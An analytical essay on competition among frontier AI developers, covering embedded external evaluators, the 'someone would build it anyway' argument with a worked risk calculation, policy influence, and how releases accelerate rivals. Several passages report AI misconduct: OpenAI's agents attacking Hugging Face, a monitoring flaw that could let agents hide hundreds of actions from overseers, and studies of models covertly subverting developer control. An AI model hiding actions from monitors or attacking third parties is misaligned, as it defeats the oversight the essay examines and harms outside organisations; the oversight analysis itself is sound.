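The most recent case concerns embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to giving such a team continuing access. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. He cited a precedent in banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own employees. Anthropic made the commitment unilaterally but also called on governments to require the same of other frontier companies.

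On the same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that his company would match it. *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)* (Puel, 2026), a commentary published with a French translation that evening, already noted Altman's support. The two pledges came only hours apart, so Altman was almost certainly answering Amodei.

Anthropic and OpenAI had already let evaluators in, though. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems to find weaknesses. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic collaborated with METR on a study of what new models could get away with inside the companies that built them. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes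 an embedded pilot that OpenAI ran from 21 July to 11 August. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary.

These arrangements were short or narrow. The September pledges went much further, but turning them into contracts proved difficult. In October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared for their trade secrets. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* covers this report and the terms Anthropic announced on 15 October. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space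 and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can publicly dispute them as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

METR is so far the only evaluator with this level of access. Anthropic has set up two lower tiers, and evaluators in the lowest, including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need its approval to publish. Yet Anthropic's own conditions for a good evaluator are expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Only the METR arrangement comes close to meeting them, and even there Anthropic redacted much of what METR had found most informative in its first report.

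OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It signed agreements with METR and three other research groups, each with its own task.

| Evaluator and host | What it assesses | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower scope than METR had proposed |
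| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly subvert their developer's control, and whether OpenAI could detect it | Four months; OpenAI approves staff contacts |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; nothing publishable on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Internal workings of models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

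The evaluators' own descriptions show the difference from the pledge. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access, which begins in early December, "is not comparable to" that of an employee. Transluce's staff can request more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes "scoped rules of access" for its team of six. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), METR had proposed in October that evaluators should ideally have much the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

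Restrictions on conversation may matter as much as restrictions on data. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who points out that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She argues that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. If someone OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's promise of employee-like access "an awkward overpromise". OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

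The evaluators won some protections. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions, and OpenAI can't demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce takes no payment, will report which access requests OpenAI refused, and will give its unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. These terms improve on those of the summer pilot, when METR and Redwood could not disclose redactions independently.

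It is harder to tell whether OpenAI's programme is a copy of Anthropic's than whether Altman's pledge was. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI had all signed a White House accord on independent evaluations (UA.News, *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*). OpenAI linked its programme to that accord in a passage quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The announcement did not mention Altman's pledge, as Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (thezvi). OpenAI was also under pressure after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July, an incident that Amodei gives as one of his reasons for writing the September essay.

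Amodei's pledge probably explains the timing and wording of Altman's, but the incident and the accord would probably have led OpenAI to accept some outside assessment anyway. The pledge still gave reporters and former employees a standard for judging OpenAI's programme. They compared it with the "employee-like access" described in Amodei's essay and concluded that it fell short. Without that phrase, four agreements with respected evaluators might have seemed generous.

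### When the standard is too low

Mowshowitz's main objection is that the safety standard at Anthropic's "top" is badly inadequate. He argues that by competing at the frontier, Anthropic induces other companies to race towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) as well as towards its safety standard. If that standard would not make such systems safe even when every company met it, the danger arrives sooner and the precautions are still insufficient. He adds that, by Amodei's own admission, a company can get others to improve their safety practices from second place.

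Some evidence suggests that the standard is low. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI doing its own research and development, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey about how people used its model. METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed the questions. A rival that copied this analysis would have copied its faults. However, outsiders know about the faults because Anthropic published its reasoning and METR published a critical review. Public risk analyses are meant to expose such faults, but this improves safety practice only if somebody acts on the criticism.

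A defender of Anthropic can also reply that a practice is worth spreading if it leaves the world safer than it would otherwise have been, even if it doesn't make AI safe. This answers the complaint that the standard is low, but not the complaint that both races run at once, because the comparison must also include the acceleration. In response to the second complaint, Amodei wants laws as well as imitation. The laws would require audits, embedded evaluators and limits on the speed of AI-driven AI research, so that developers meet a higher standard together and no company loses its position by going first. Mowshowitz supports several of these proposals. They disagree mainly about whether careful developers can make powerful AI safe, and about how much acceleration is acceptable in exchange for influence until such laws exist.

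The three cases support Mowshowitz on that narrower point. Anthropic was behind when it published Constitutional AI and its safety framework, and roughly level with OpenAI when it pledged to admit evaluators. It influenced other companies without a clear lead, though a lead might have given it more influence.

Dubach proposes testing the whole mechanism by comparing how quickly safety practices and capabilities spread. He judged that the evidence up to May 2026 leaned towards capabilities spreading faster. OpenAI took about 13 weeks to follow Anthropic with a safety framework, and Google DeepMind took about 34. Google's use of Constitutional AI became public after a year, and OpenAI's partial version of embedded evaluation after nine weeks. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, a new best model kept its lead for a median of about seven weeks. The comparison is a little unfair, because companies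 are already working on their next model when a rival releases one but may be unprepared for a new safety practice. Still, nothing in these cases suggests that safety practices spread faster.

### When weaker practices spread

If companies watch each other this closely, they may copy a competitor's decision to weaken safeguards as readily as a decision to strengthen them. A manager who wants to drop an expensive safeguard can point out that the most safety-minded competitor has already dropped it. Such a manager could cite Anthropic's own record. According to Obsolete, the company promised in 2023 to define the capability thresholds and warning signs for its fourth level of risk before it trained models at the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections, but without the detailed warning signs it had promised for the fourth. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy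 was outdated and that a later revision had changed how the levels worked. Some developers' frameworks now contain clauses that loosen their requirements if a rival does less.

When two companies share a bad practice, that doesn't prove one copied the other, and the same is true of good practices. Anthropic and OpenAI both tried to control what evaluators could publish, but both had trade secrets to protect, so neither needed the other's example.

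The reply to this objection is that recruitment and publicity tend to favour stronger safety practice. Hardly anyone turns down a job because the company has too many safeguards, and the press doesn't praise a developer for a thinner risk report. Weaker practice, however, brings savings that encourage a retreat whether or not anyone outside notices. Obsolete found that the main version history of Anthropic's policy did not explicitly flag the dropped promise, although a marked-up document linked from the same page discussed it, so a recruit comparing two employers would probably have missed the change.

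Which way practices spread may thus depend on whether outsiders can see them. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that such evaluations may achieve little unless their findings influence decisions about development. METR's remit at Anthropic includes the company's safety practices, but Mowshowitz notes that none of the four assessments at OpenAI checks whether the company is keeping its own safety commitments.

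## Whether someone else would build it anyway, and what a voice in policy is worth

Influence over rivals helps only if the rivals would build dangerous models anyway. If a careful company could prevent such models by staying out of the field, it should stay out. Companies that enter for safety reasons therefore rely on a replacement argument, which holds that powerful AI is coming whatever they do, so careful developers should be among those who build it.

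### The argument in the developers' own words

OpenAI made an early version of this argument in its Charter of April 2018. It wrote that to address the effects of artificial general intelligence (AGI) on society, it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

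The Charter also commits OpenAI to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. This follows from the replacement argument, since a company that competes because others would do the job badly loses that reason once someone else is doing it well. But OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements, so it would largely decide for itself whether a rival qualified. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a later statement of what guides OpenAI, includes neither the claim about the cutting edge nor the promise to stop competing. Altman writes instead that no AI lab can ensure a good future alone.

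Anthropic's version of the argument is conditional. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the character it wants its models to have, Anthropic calls its strategy "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, the company would rather have safety-focused developers at the frontier than leave the frontier to others.

Elon Musk gave similar reasons for founding xAI in 2023. According to CMSWire, he said AGI was going to happen and he could be either a spectator or a participant. He argued that a spectator can do little to influence the outcome, while a participant can offer an alternative that is "hopefully better" than Google DeepMind or OpenAI. Musk had signed a call for a pause in AI development before launching the company, and Fortune (2023) reported that Reid Hoffman, a former OpenAI board member, criticized this. But the two positions are compatible, because someone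 can want every developer to stop and still prefer to compete if they won't.

One difficulty with the argument that someone else would build powerful AI anyway is that it may be true partly because several people have acted on it. Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015 as a counterweight to Google, and former OpenAI researchers went on to found Anthropic. By 2023, Musk wanted a counterweight to OpenAI as well. Each new company responded to existing developers and then became one that the next founder worried about.

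In the national version of this argument, the less careful developer is an authoritarian state. Amodei writes that not building the technology would deprive humanity of its benefits or place AI "in the hands of authoritarian powers".

### When entry lowers the risk

A small calculation shows what must be true for the argument to hold. Suppose somebody will reach a dangerous capability, and the risk of catastrophe depends on who gets there first. Let r_o be the risk if another developer is first and r_c the risk if the careful developer is. If the careful developer enters, it has a chance p of being first. Its example lowers r_o by b, but its entry speeds up the field, which increases the risk by an amount a whoever is first.

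Without entry, the risk is r_o. With entry, it is

p × r_c + (1 − p) × (r_o − b) + a.

Subtracting one from the other gives the condition under which entry makes the world safer:

p(r_o − r_c) + (1 − p)b > a.

As an illustration with invented numbers, take p = 0.25, r_o = 0.20, r_c = 0.12 and b = 0.02. The left side is then

0.25 × 0.08 + 0.75 × 0.02 = 0.035.

A careful developer's entry reduces the overall risk if the resulting acceleration adds less than 3.5 percentage points to it. More than 40% of those 3.5 points comes from cases in which the careful developer loses the race but has made the winner somewhat safer.

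The condition also assumes that somebody else would certainly reach the capability if the careful developer stayed out. Let q be the chance that nobody would, at least during the period in question, and suppose the developer's entry reduces this chance to zero. The left side then has to exceed a + q × r_o. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Acceleration risk at which entry stops helping |
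|---|---|
| None | 3.5 points |
| The careful developer is less likely to be first (p = 0.10) | 2.6 points |
| The careful developer is only slightly safer (r_c = 0.18) | 2.0 points |
| Its example has no effect on others (b = 0) | 2.0 points |
| Without it, there is a 10% chance that nobody builds the capability (q = 0.10) | 1.5 points |

The result is very sensitive to q. With the original numbers, if q is above 0.175, entry raises the risk even if it doesn't accelerate anyone else.

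### Which numbers are in dispute

If a single company left the field in 2026, the chance that this would prevent frontier AI from being built is probably close to zero. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are all at the frontier, and several American and Chinese developers are less than a year behind. A founder in 2015 or 2018 had less reason to be confident that someone else would build it, since fewer companies were trying. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) rejects the idea that any particular AI future is inevitable, because regulation changes what companies find profitable to build. That is a good reason to think governments could stop or redirect development, but a weaker reason to think one company could do so by leaving.

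Customers sometimes replace a careful developer's product with someone else's. Clément Delangue, co-founder of Hugging Face, told the UN Security Council that his company had relied on a Chinese model when responding to the July attack by OpenAI's agents. Mint's *AI at UNGA 2026* (2026) reports that the Chinese model had fewer restrictions than comparable American tools. Hugging Face wanted the model for defence, but an attacker could make the same switch, so a developer's restrictions protect people less when a capable substitute is available.

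The value of p depends on how often the careful developer leads. On Epoch AI's index, OpenAI held first place for about 80% of the time between early 2024 and mid-2026, so no rival had more than about a one-in-five chance of leading on a given day. Anthropic has done better since. But when leads last only weeks, being first may not help much. If others reach the same dangerous capability seven weeks later, their models will pose the same danger. The lead then helps only if the careful developer uses the time, for example to warn governments or repair vulnerable software. Otherwise most of the benefit of entry has to come through b, which a company can often achieve from second place.

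People also disagree about whether the careful developer is much safer. In its 2023 essay, Anthropic says it is uncertain how hard AI safety will be and describes three kinds of scenario. In optimistic scenarios, existing safety techniques are largely sufficient, so r_o and r_c are both low and it matters little who is first. In pessimistic scenarios, nobody can make very capable AI safe, so both are high and it again matters little who is first. The two risks are likely to differ substantially only in intermediate scenarios, where safety is hard but achievable. The replacement argument therefore depends on how difficult the technical problem is as well as on how responsible the company is.

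The record so far doesn't establish how large the difference is. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic has had incidents similar to OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, though less severe. The lower severity is consistent with a real safety advantage, but a handful of cases can't show whether that advantage would hold for much more capable models.

The national version of this argument supports a weaker conclusion than developers usually draw from it. If a Chinese lead would be very dangerous, democracies need some developers at the frontier, but that doesn't show that they need another. Chinese models trail the American frontier by months, while the leading American companies are usually separated by weeks. If Anthropic had never existed, OpenAI and Google would probably still have been ahead of China.

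How dangerous a Chinese lead would be is also disputed. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but objects that Amodei doesn't explain which capabilities China would lead in, by how much or for how long. A better model doesn't by itself produce drones, which also require factories, minerals, energy and trained engineers. Bauschard also sees a tension in Amodei's essay, because Amodei warns that AI may escape human control when he discusses safety but assumes that it will obey the government that owns it when he discusses China. If AI may not obey anyone, arriving first is less of an advantage. Bauschard adds that an overwhelming American lead could provoke a conflict if Chinese leaders decided to act before it became permanent.

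### What a frontier model adds to a voice in policy

Developers also expect that being at the frontier will give them influence over governments. Anthropic says in the same constitution that its commercial success allows it to have a greater impact on policy issues and industry norms. This influence would be another benefit on the left side of the calculation.

The size of the benefit depends on what the same people could achieve without a frontier model. Suppose a law would cut the risk by 3 percentage points, and a developer's support makes it 10 percentage points more likely to pass than if its staff had campaigned from a university or a nonprofit. The benefit is 0.10 × 3 = 0.3 percentage points. These figures are again invented, but a developer has to change important laws often to compensate for much acceleration.

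The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 at first appears to be good evidence that building frontier models gives companies influence. President Trump presented it with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI, all six of whom signed. Five of these companies build large general-purpose models, while Nvidia mainly sells the chips. Microsoft's Satya Nadella, Amazon's Jeff Bezos, AMD's Lisa Su and Palantir's Alex Karp attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. No academic or safety nonprofit signed either.

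However, the companies that signed the accord are also the ones whose practices it is meant to change. It calls for four layers of control: internal monitoring, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an independent external evaluator, and a board committee to oversee all three. The list of signatories shows which companies the government wanted to supervise, but those companies may not have persuaded it.

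The accord is weaker than what Amodei, one of its signatories, had asked for. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he proposed that qualified third parties test models above a threshold of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other risks worse. Testing would be mandatory, and the government could block a model it judged too dangerous. The accord includes outside evaluation but has no legal force and gives nobody the power to block a model. According to the Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, Amodei and Altman had both pushed for government guardrails, while Trump continued to favour light regulation. Amodei signed the accord, as did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI got the binding rules its chief executive had called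 for. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to develop standards, which governments could later write into law, so the accord may prove more valuable to them than it looks.

The national version of the replacement argument may have weakened their case, because a developer that tells the government it must build frontier models to stay ahead of China gives the government a reason not to restrict it. Trump also signed an order in 2026 seeking voluntary government review of new models, but he had scrapped earlier plans to sign it. WNYC's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* reports that he had worried the order would hurt American companies' lead in the global race.

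When the UN Security Council debated AI in September 2025, the briefers were Secretary-General António Guterres and two academics, Yoshua Bengio and Yejin Choi (CADE Project, *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*). On 23 September 2026, the briefers included Altman, Amodei and Delangue, along with Bengio, who co-chairs a scientific panel on AI that the UN General Assembly created (Reuters report in The Times of Israel, *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*). Frontier developers had gained a hearing that they did not have the year before. But Bengio spoke both times without running a company, and Delangue's company is known for hosting other people's models.

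Amodei asked the Council for agreements against using AI to develop biological weapons, common testing standards, better verification, and international reporting of serious incidents. At the same meeting, the United States opposed a global regulator, and the White House adviser Michael Kratsios wanted cooperation to focus on sharing best practices, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). The invitation to speak is evidence that the Council was paying attention, but there is little sign so far that Amodei's appearance changed any government's position.

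State law is a better test, because states have passed binding rules. Amodei writes that Anthropic helped to pass California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315. People outside the frontier companies did much of the work on SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. State senator Scott Wiener wrote the bill, advocacy groups sponsored it, and it drew on a report by academics whom the governor had convened. Anthropic endorsed it in September 2025, three weeks before the governor signed it. That probably made it harder for opponents to claim that no leading developer could accept the law. Anthropic may have had more influence on the law's content two years earlier, when it published the kind of safety framework that SB 53 now requires, even though it was not in the lead at the time.

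Policymakers also listened to other developers before they had a leading product, or any product. Clark (2018) presented OpenAI's new Charter to a congressional committee in April 2018, two years before the company sold access to a language model. When Amodei testified to the Senate in July 2023, GPT-4 was well ahead of Anthropic's models, and the other two witnesses, Bengio and Stuart Russell, were academics.

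A frontier developer does have two advantages that are harder to replace, one of which is money. Amodei promises substantial financial backing for Anthropic's legislative proposals, and OpenAI lists lobbying, political action committees and politically active nonprofits among the ways it advances its policy priorities. Donors could in principle fund the same work, but few have the income of a frontier company, and rival developers spend their own money on policies that may conflict with safety rules.

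Building a frontier model can also influence policy by producing evidence of AI's risks. Amodei argues that Anthropic's Mythos model proved that AI poses real risks to cybersecurity and made policymakers more willing to act. This is probably the best argument that building frontier models can change policy. But if rivals would soon have built a similar model, as the replacement argument assumes, similar evidence would soon have followed. In that case, Anthropic provided the evidence only some months earlier, and perhaps disclosed it more fully than a rival would have. Those months could matter to a legislature, but getting evidence sooner is a much smaller benefit than getting evidence that would not otherwise exist.

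### Whose interests the argument serves

Critics worry that developers will use this influence for regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules in its own favour, often by making them expensive for newcomers. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser at the time, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear. Academics had raised a similar concern in 2023, when the White House announced voluntary commitments from AI companies. The political economist Victor Menaldo said that established firms could game such agreements while newcomers had no say (Michigan Public, 2023).

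Karpf thinks Amodei believes what he writes, but he argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company would revise them if they got in its way. Anthropic wants the government to require tests and audits that the company already carries out, so the new costs would fall mainly on competitors. Karpf also doubts that embedded evaluators can stay independent. If they earn far less than the employees they sit beside, he expects them either to seek jobs at the company or to be outmatched by its staff. He adds that bank supervisors have authority because the government requires banks to admit them.

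Amodei agrees with that last point, since he wants governments to make other companies admit evaluators too. He also calls for a power to block models, which is hard to reconcile with Karpf's description of his position as a request for self-regulation. That power would most threaten the company with the most capable new model, which has often been Anthropic in 2026. SB 53 doesn't fit the charge well either, because its main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

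Still, rules can protect the leading companies even if they don't apply to start-ups. A smaller frontier developer would have to pay for the same tests out of less revenue, and a common limit on the pace of progress would tend to keep the companies in the order they were in when it began. A rule that serves its sponsor can also reduce risk, as a mandatory test for help with biological weapons could. The greater danger is that a legislature that mostly hears from developers may never seriously consider the rules they don't propose. Karpf, for example, cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, for the view that the agency could do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm.

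The same suspicion applies to the replacement argument. Nobody can observe the world in which the founders stayed out, and the argument justifies a choice that would also make them rich and influential. Matuschak found that Anthropic's 2023 essay left out these incentives. Every term in the calculation is an estimate, and the founders' incentives are a reason to distrust their estimates, though not proof that the argument is false.

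One safeguard is for the company to state in advance what would make it stop. OpenAI's promise to assist a rival was an attempt at this. In a 2023 essay, Anthropic similarly said that in a pessimistic scenario it expected to sound the alarm and might direct its efforts towards halting AI progress. It warned that the signs of such a scenario could be sudden and hard to spot, but gave no threshold for concluding that it was in one.

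In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, decided that he should leave. Infobae reports that he accused the industry of gambling with people's lives and told NBC that he blamed the institution rather than the people in it. In the calculation, his claim implies that good intentions do little to lower r_c, because the company has to keep up with its rivals whatever its staff believe. Infobae argues that Amodei's essay, published shortly afterwards, repeats Coxon's diagnosis and differs only on the remedy. Anthropic would admit evaluators unilaterally, but it made slowing down depend on other companies and governments.

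One resignation from a company with thousands of employees is weak evidence that Coxon is right, and many of his former colleagues have the same information and have stayed. Their decision isn't independent evidence either, because people who reject the replacement argument are less likely to join Anthropic and more likely to leave. The company's staff will therefore tend to agree with the argument even if it is wrong. Those who stay can apply the same argument to Coxon's job and reply that his departure makes Anthropic's models more dangerous if his successor cares less about safety.

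## How a strong release speeds up rivals

Amodei accepts that leading accelerates the field, but nobody has measured by how much. The best available evidence is what other companies did in the weeks and months after a strong release. Some of those responses are well documented, while others are linked to the release by little more than timing. In every case, the rival already had work under way and might have done much the same without the release.

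### How the speed-up works

When a company releases a strong model, its rivals learn that a capability is within reach. They can stop spending money on dead ends, and sometimes they can guess the method. In March 2022, for instance, OpenAI gave GPT-3 the ability to insert text into the middle of a document, which was puzzling because GPT models only predict what comes next. An outside researcher guessed that OpenAI had moved the middle passage of its training documents to the end, so that the model saw the text on both sides first. A paper OpenAI published that July described the same method.

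Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's report on the company's pace partly by arguing that publishing the details risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also called the details commercially sensitive, so safety wasn't the only motive. Rivals can learn much less from a finished model than from such details, although they can copy some of its capability by distillation, which means training their own models on its outputs.

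A release can also attract money and customers, and this seems to have mattered more than proof of capability in the early years. The journalist Karen Hao describes in her history of OpenAI how GPT-3 impressed researchers at Google, Meta and several Chinese companies in 2020 by showing what large models could do. Jeff Dean, then head of Google Research, urged his division to pool its computing power and train one giant model, but Google's leaders did not agree until ChatGPT showed them that the public wanted such models.

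A strong release first affects when rivals launch their own models. A company with a nearly finished model has a reason to launch it before customers settle on a competitor's. It can do this within days, whereas a model funded by a new budget may take a year or more.

Methods also spread when staff change employers. Geoffrey Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019 and circulated a memo there arguing for larger language models. DeepMind later put more resources into them, partly because of GPT-3. Anthropic began when Amodei and six senior colleagues, several of whom had worked on GPT-3, left OpenAI. A new employee can save a company months of work without bringing any secret files, just by knowing which approach to devote computing power to.

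### ChatGPT and the model Anthropic held back

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. According to Goldman (2025), Google declared a "code red", an internal emergency, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, warned that the chatbot could threaten the future of Search. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, merged its two main AI laboratories in April and released the first Gemini models in December. Microsoft was also putting OpenAI's technology into its own search engine, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said of Google that he wanted people to know "that we made them dance". Google was reacting to Microsoft as well as to ChatGPT, but the link between ChatGPT and Google's response is unusually clear.

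Anthropic could have started this race itself by releasing the first Claude earlier. *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's TIME profile, recounts that Amodei held the model back in summer 2022 to avoid triggering a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous models. ChatGPT came out about three months later. Amodei told Perrigo that he suspected he had made the right choice, "but it's not totally clear-cut".

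Amodei has since more firmly defended the decision to hold Claude back. On a podcast quoted by NDTV, he said that only a few companies could see at the time how powerful the models were, and he called the situation a "one-time overhang". Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* also quotes him as saying that holding Claude back was "very commercially expensive".

An unreleased model can also hurry a rival. Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in 2023 that rumours of an Anthropic chatbot had spread inside OpenAI before its leaders told staff to launch one within weeks. If that account is right, the unreleased Claude helped bring about ChatGPT's release. Anthropic's decision to hold Claude back still had some value, since a rumour would hardly have spurred Google's executives to act as ChatGPT's millions of users did. But the decision probably delayed the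 public race by months at most.

### Claude 3

Anthropic released Claude 3 on 4 March 2024. Its launch announcement described the strongest version, Opus, as "leading the frontier of general intelligence", and Perrigo agreed that it was by some measures the most capable public model.

OpenAI released an improved GPT-4 Turbo on 9 April and GPT-4o on 13 May, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The May date suggests that OpenAI was thinking about Google at least as much as Anthropic. No known memo or statement links either release to Claude 3, so the only evidence for a link is the timing.

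If GPT-4o would have come out in May anyway, Claude 3 gave the public a model better than GPT-4 about ten weeks earlier than it would otherwise have had one. Claude 3 could have had a larger effect on investment or on what rivals attempted next, but the release dates don't show whether it did.

### DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025 as an open-weight model, with a paper on how it had trained the model to reason. R1 performed nearly as well as OpenAI's o1 at a much lower price. A week later, DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store, and Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day because investors feared that good models would need fewer chips.

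R1 is primarily an example of a rival catching up. OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024 but hid the model's reasoning and did not publish the training method. DeepSeek released a comparable model a little over four months later. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, said that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. OpenAI also suspected distillation, so it is hard to separate what DeepSeek learned from o1's existence from what it may have learned from OpenAI's outputs.

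Sam Altman responded publicly to R1, calling the new competitor invigorating and writing that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". OpenAI released o3-mini, a small reasoning model, on 31 January. This matched the schedule Altman had given on 17 January, three days before R1, when he said the model would ship in about two weeks.

OpenAI's decision to show users more of its models' reasoning is easier to attribute to R1. DeepSeek let users read R1's reasoning, and Altman credited R1 with the change, which OpenAI made in February. Open-weight developers gained more from R1 than OpenAI did. Within about a week of R1's release, Hugging Face had begun a public project to reproduce its training, which would have made little sense without DeepSeek's paper.

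### Gemini 3 and OpenAI's code red

Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025, and this time OpenAI declared a "code red". Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reports that Altman sent staff a memo on 1 December calling for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT and for delays to other work, including autonomous agents and advertising. Tom's Hardware lists personalization, speed and reliability among the improvements he wanted. Fortune (2025) reports that the code red was to last eight weeks, and quotes Altman on rivals in general: "You just don't let any competitor get oxygen."

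OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, 23 days after Gemini 3. It tied with Gemini 3 Pro on a coding index cited in *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3*. Fortune called GPT-5.2 the first element of the company's counterattack. But Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, reported that Fidji Simo, OpenAI's chief executive of applications, told reporters the model was not a direct result of the code red.

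Simo was almost certainly right about the model, because OpenAI could not have planned, trained and tested a new frontier model in ten days. Tech Trenches' *When Announcements Replace Innovation* claims that the company released GPT-5.2 two to three weeks ahead of schedule. That claim is compatible with Simo's, but the blog is hostile to OpenAI and a weak source for internal plans.

There is strong evidence that priorities changed, but little evidence of an earlier launch. Work on agents slowed under the new priorities, at least officially, and agents may be more dangerous than a faster, more personal chatbot.

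Gemini 3 didn't put the same pressure on every company. In December 2025, Amodei said Anthropic had felt no need for a code red, partly because it sold mainly to businesses and had optimized its models for their needs (Tech Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Takes Subtle Shots at OpenAI, Google* (2025)). He had an interest in sounding calm, but the explanation is sensible. OpenAI had more to lose because ChatGPT competed directly with Gemini for ordinary users.

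### Whether Anthropic promised not to push the frontier

The release of Claude 3 surprised some of Anthropic's supporters, who thought the company had promised not to release a model that advanced the frontier. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, said he got the impression from talking to Amodei that the company had committed not to "meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". The independent writer Gwern Branwen described a similar conversation with Amodei in October 2022. As he understood it, Anthropic would train models at or beyond the frontier for safety research but release only second-best ones to the public, catching up only after someone else released a better model. A critic of the company later reported that Nishad Singh, a former FTX executive and another early investor, had understood the same thing.

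Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests its alignment work, remembered the strategy as looser. Before he joined, he understood that the company would think carefully about when to release models and would advance capabilities for safety research. He said its approach now rested on its Responsible Scaling Policy, under which releases depend on the safeguards in place, not on what rivals have released. Other employees said privately that holding back had been a priority for a time, though never an explicit commitment. Some outsiders attributed the affair to an honest misunderstanding that grew as people repeated it.

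The public record contains no such promise. Anthropic came closest in its 2023 essay, where it said it generally did not publish capabilities research because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It also said it aimed to be thoughtful about demonstrating frontier capabilities. A careful reader could expect Anthropic to show restraint, but not to have a rule against releasing the best model.

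In April 2023, TechCrunch reported on a fundraising document in which Anthropic said that the companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 might be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. Critics think this contradicts what Moskovitz heard. The two may be technically consistent, since a company can train the best model and keep it private, which is roughly the policy Branwen described. But investors would expect a return, and a company can't easily earn one for long from a model it doesn't sell.

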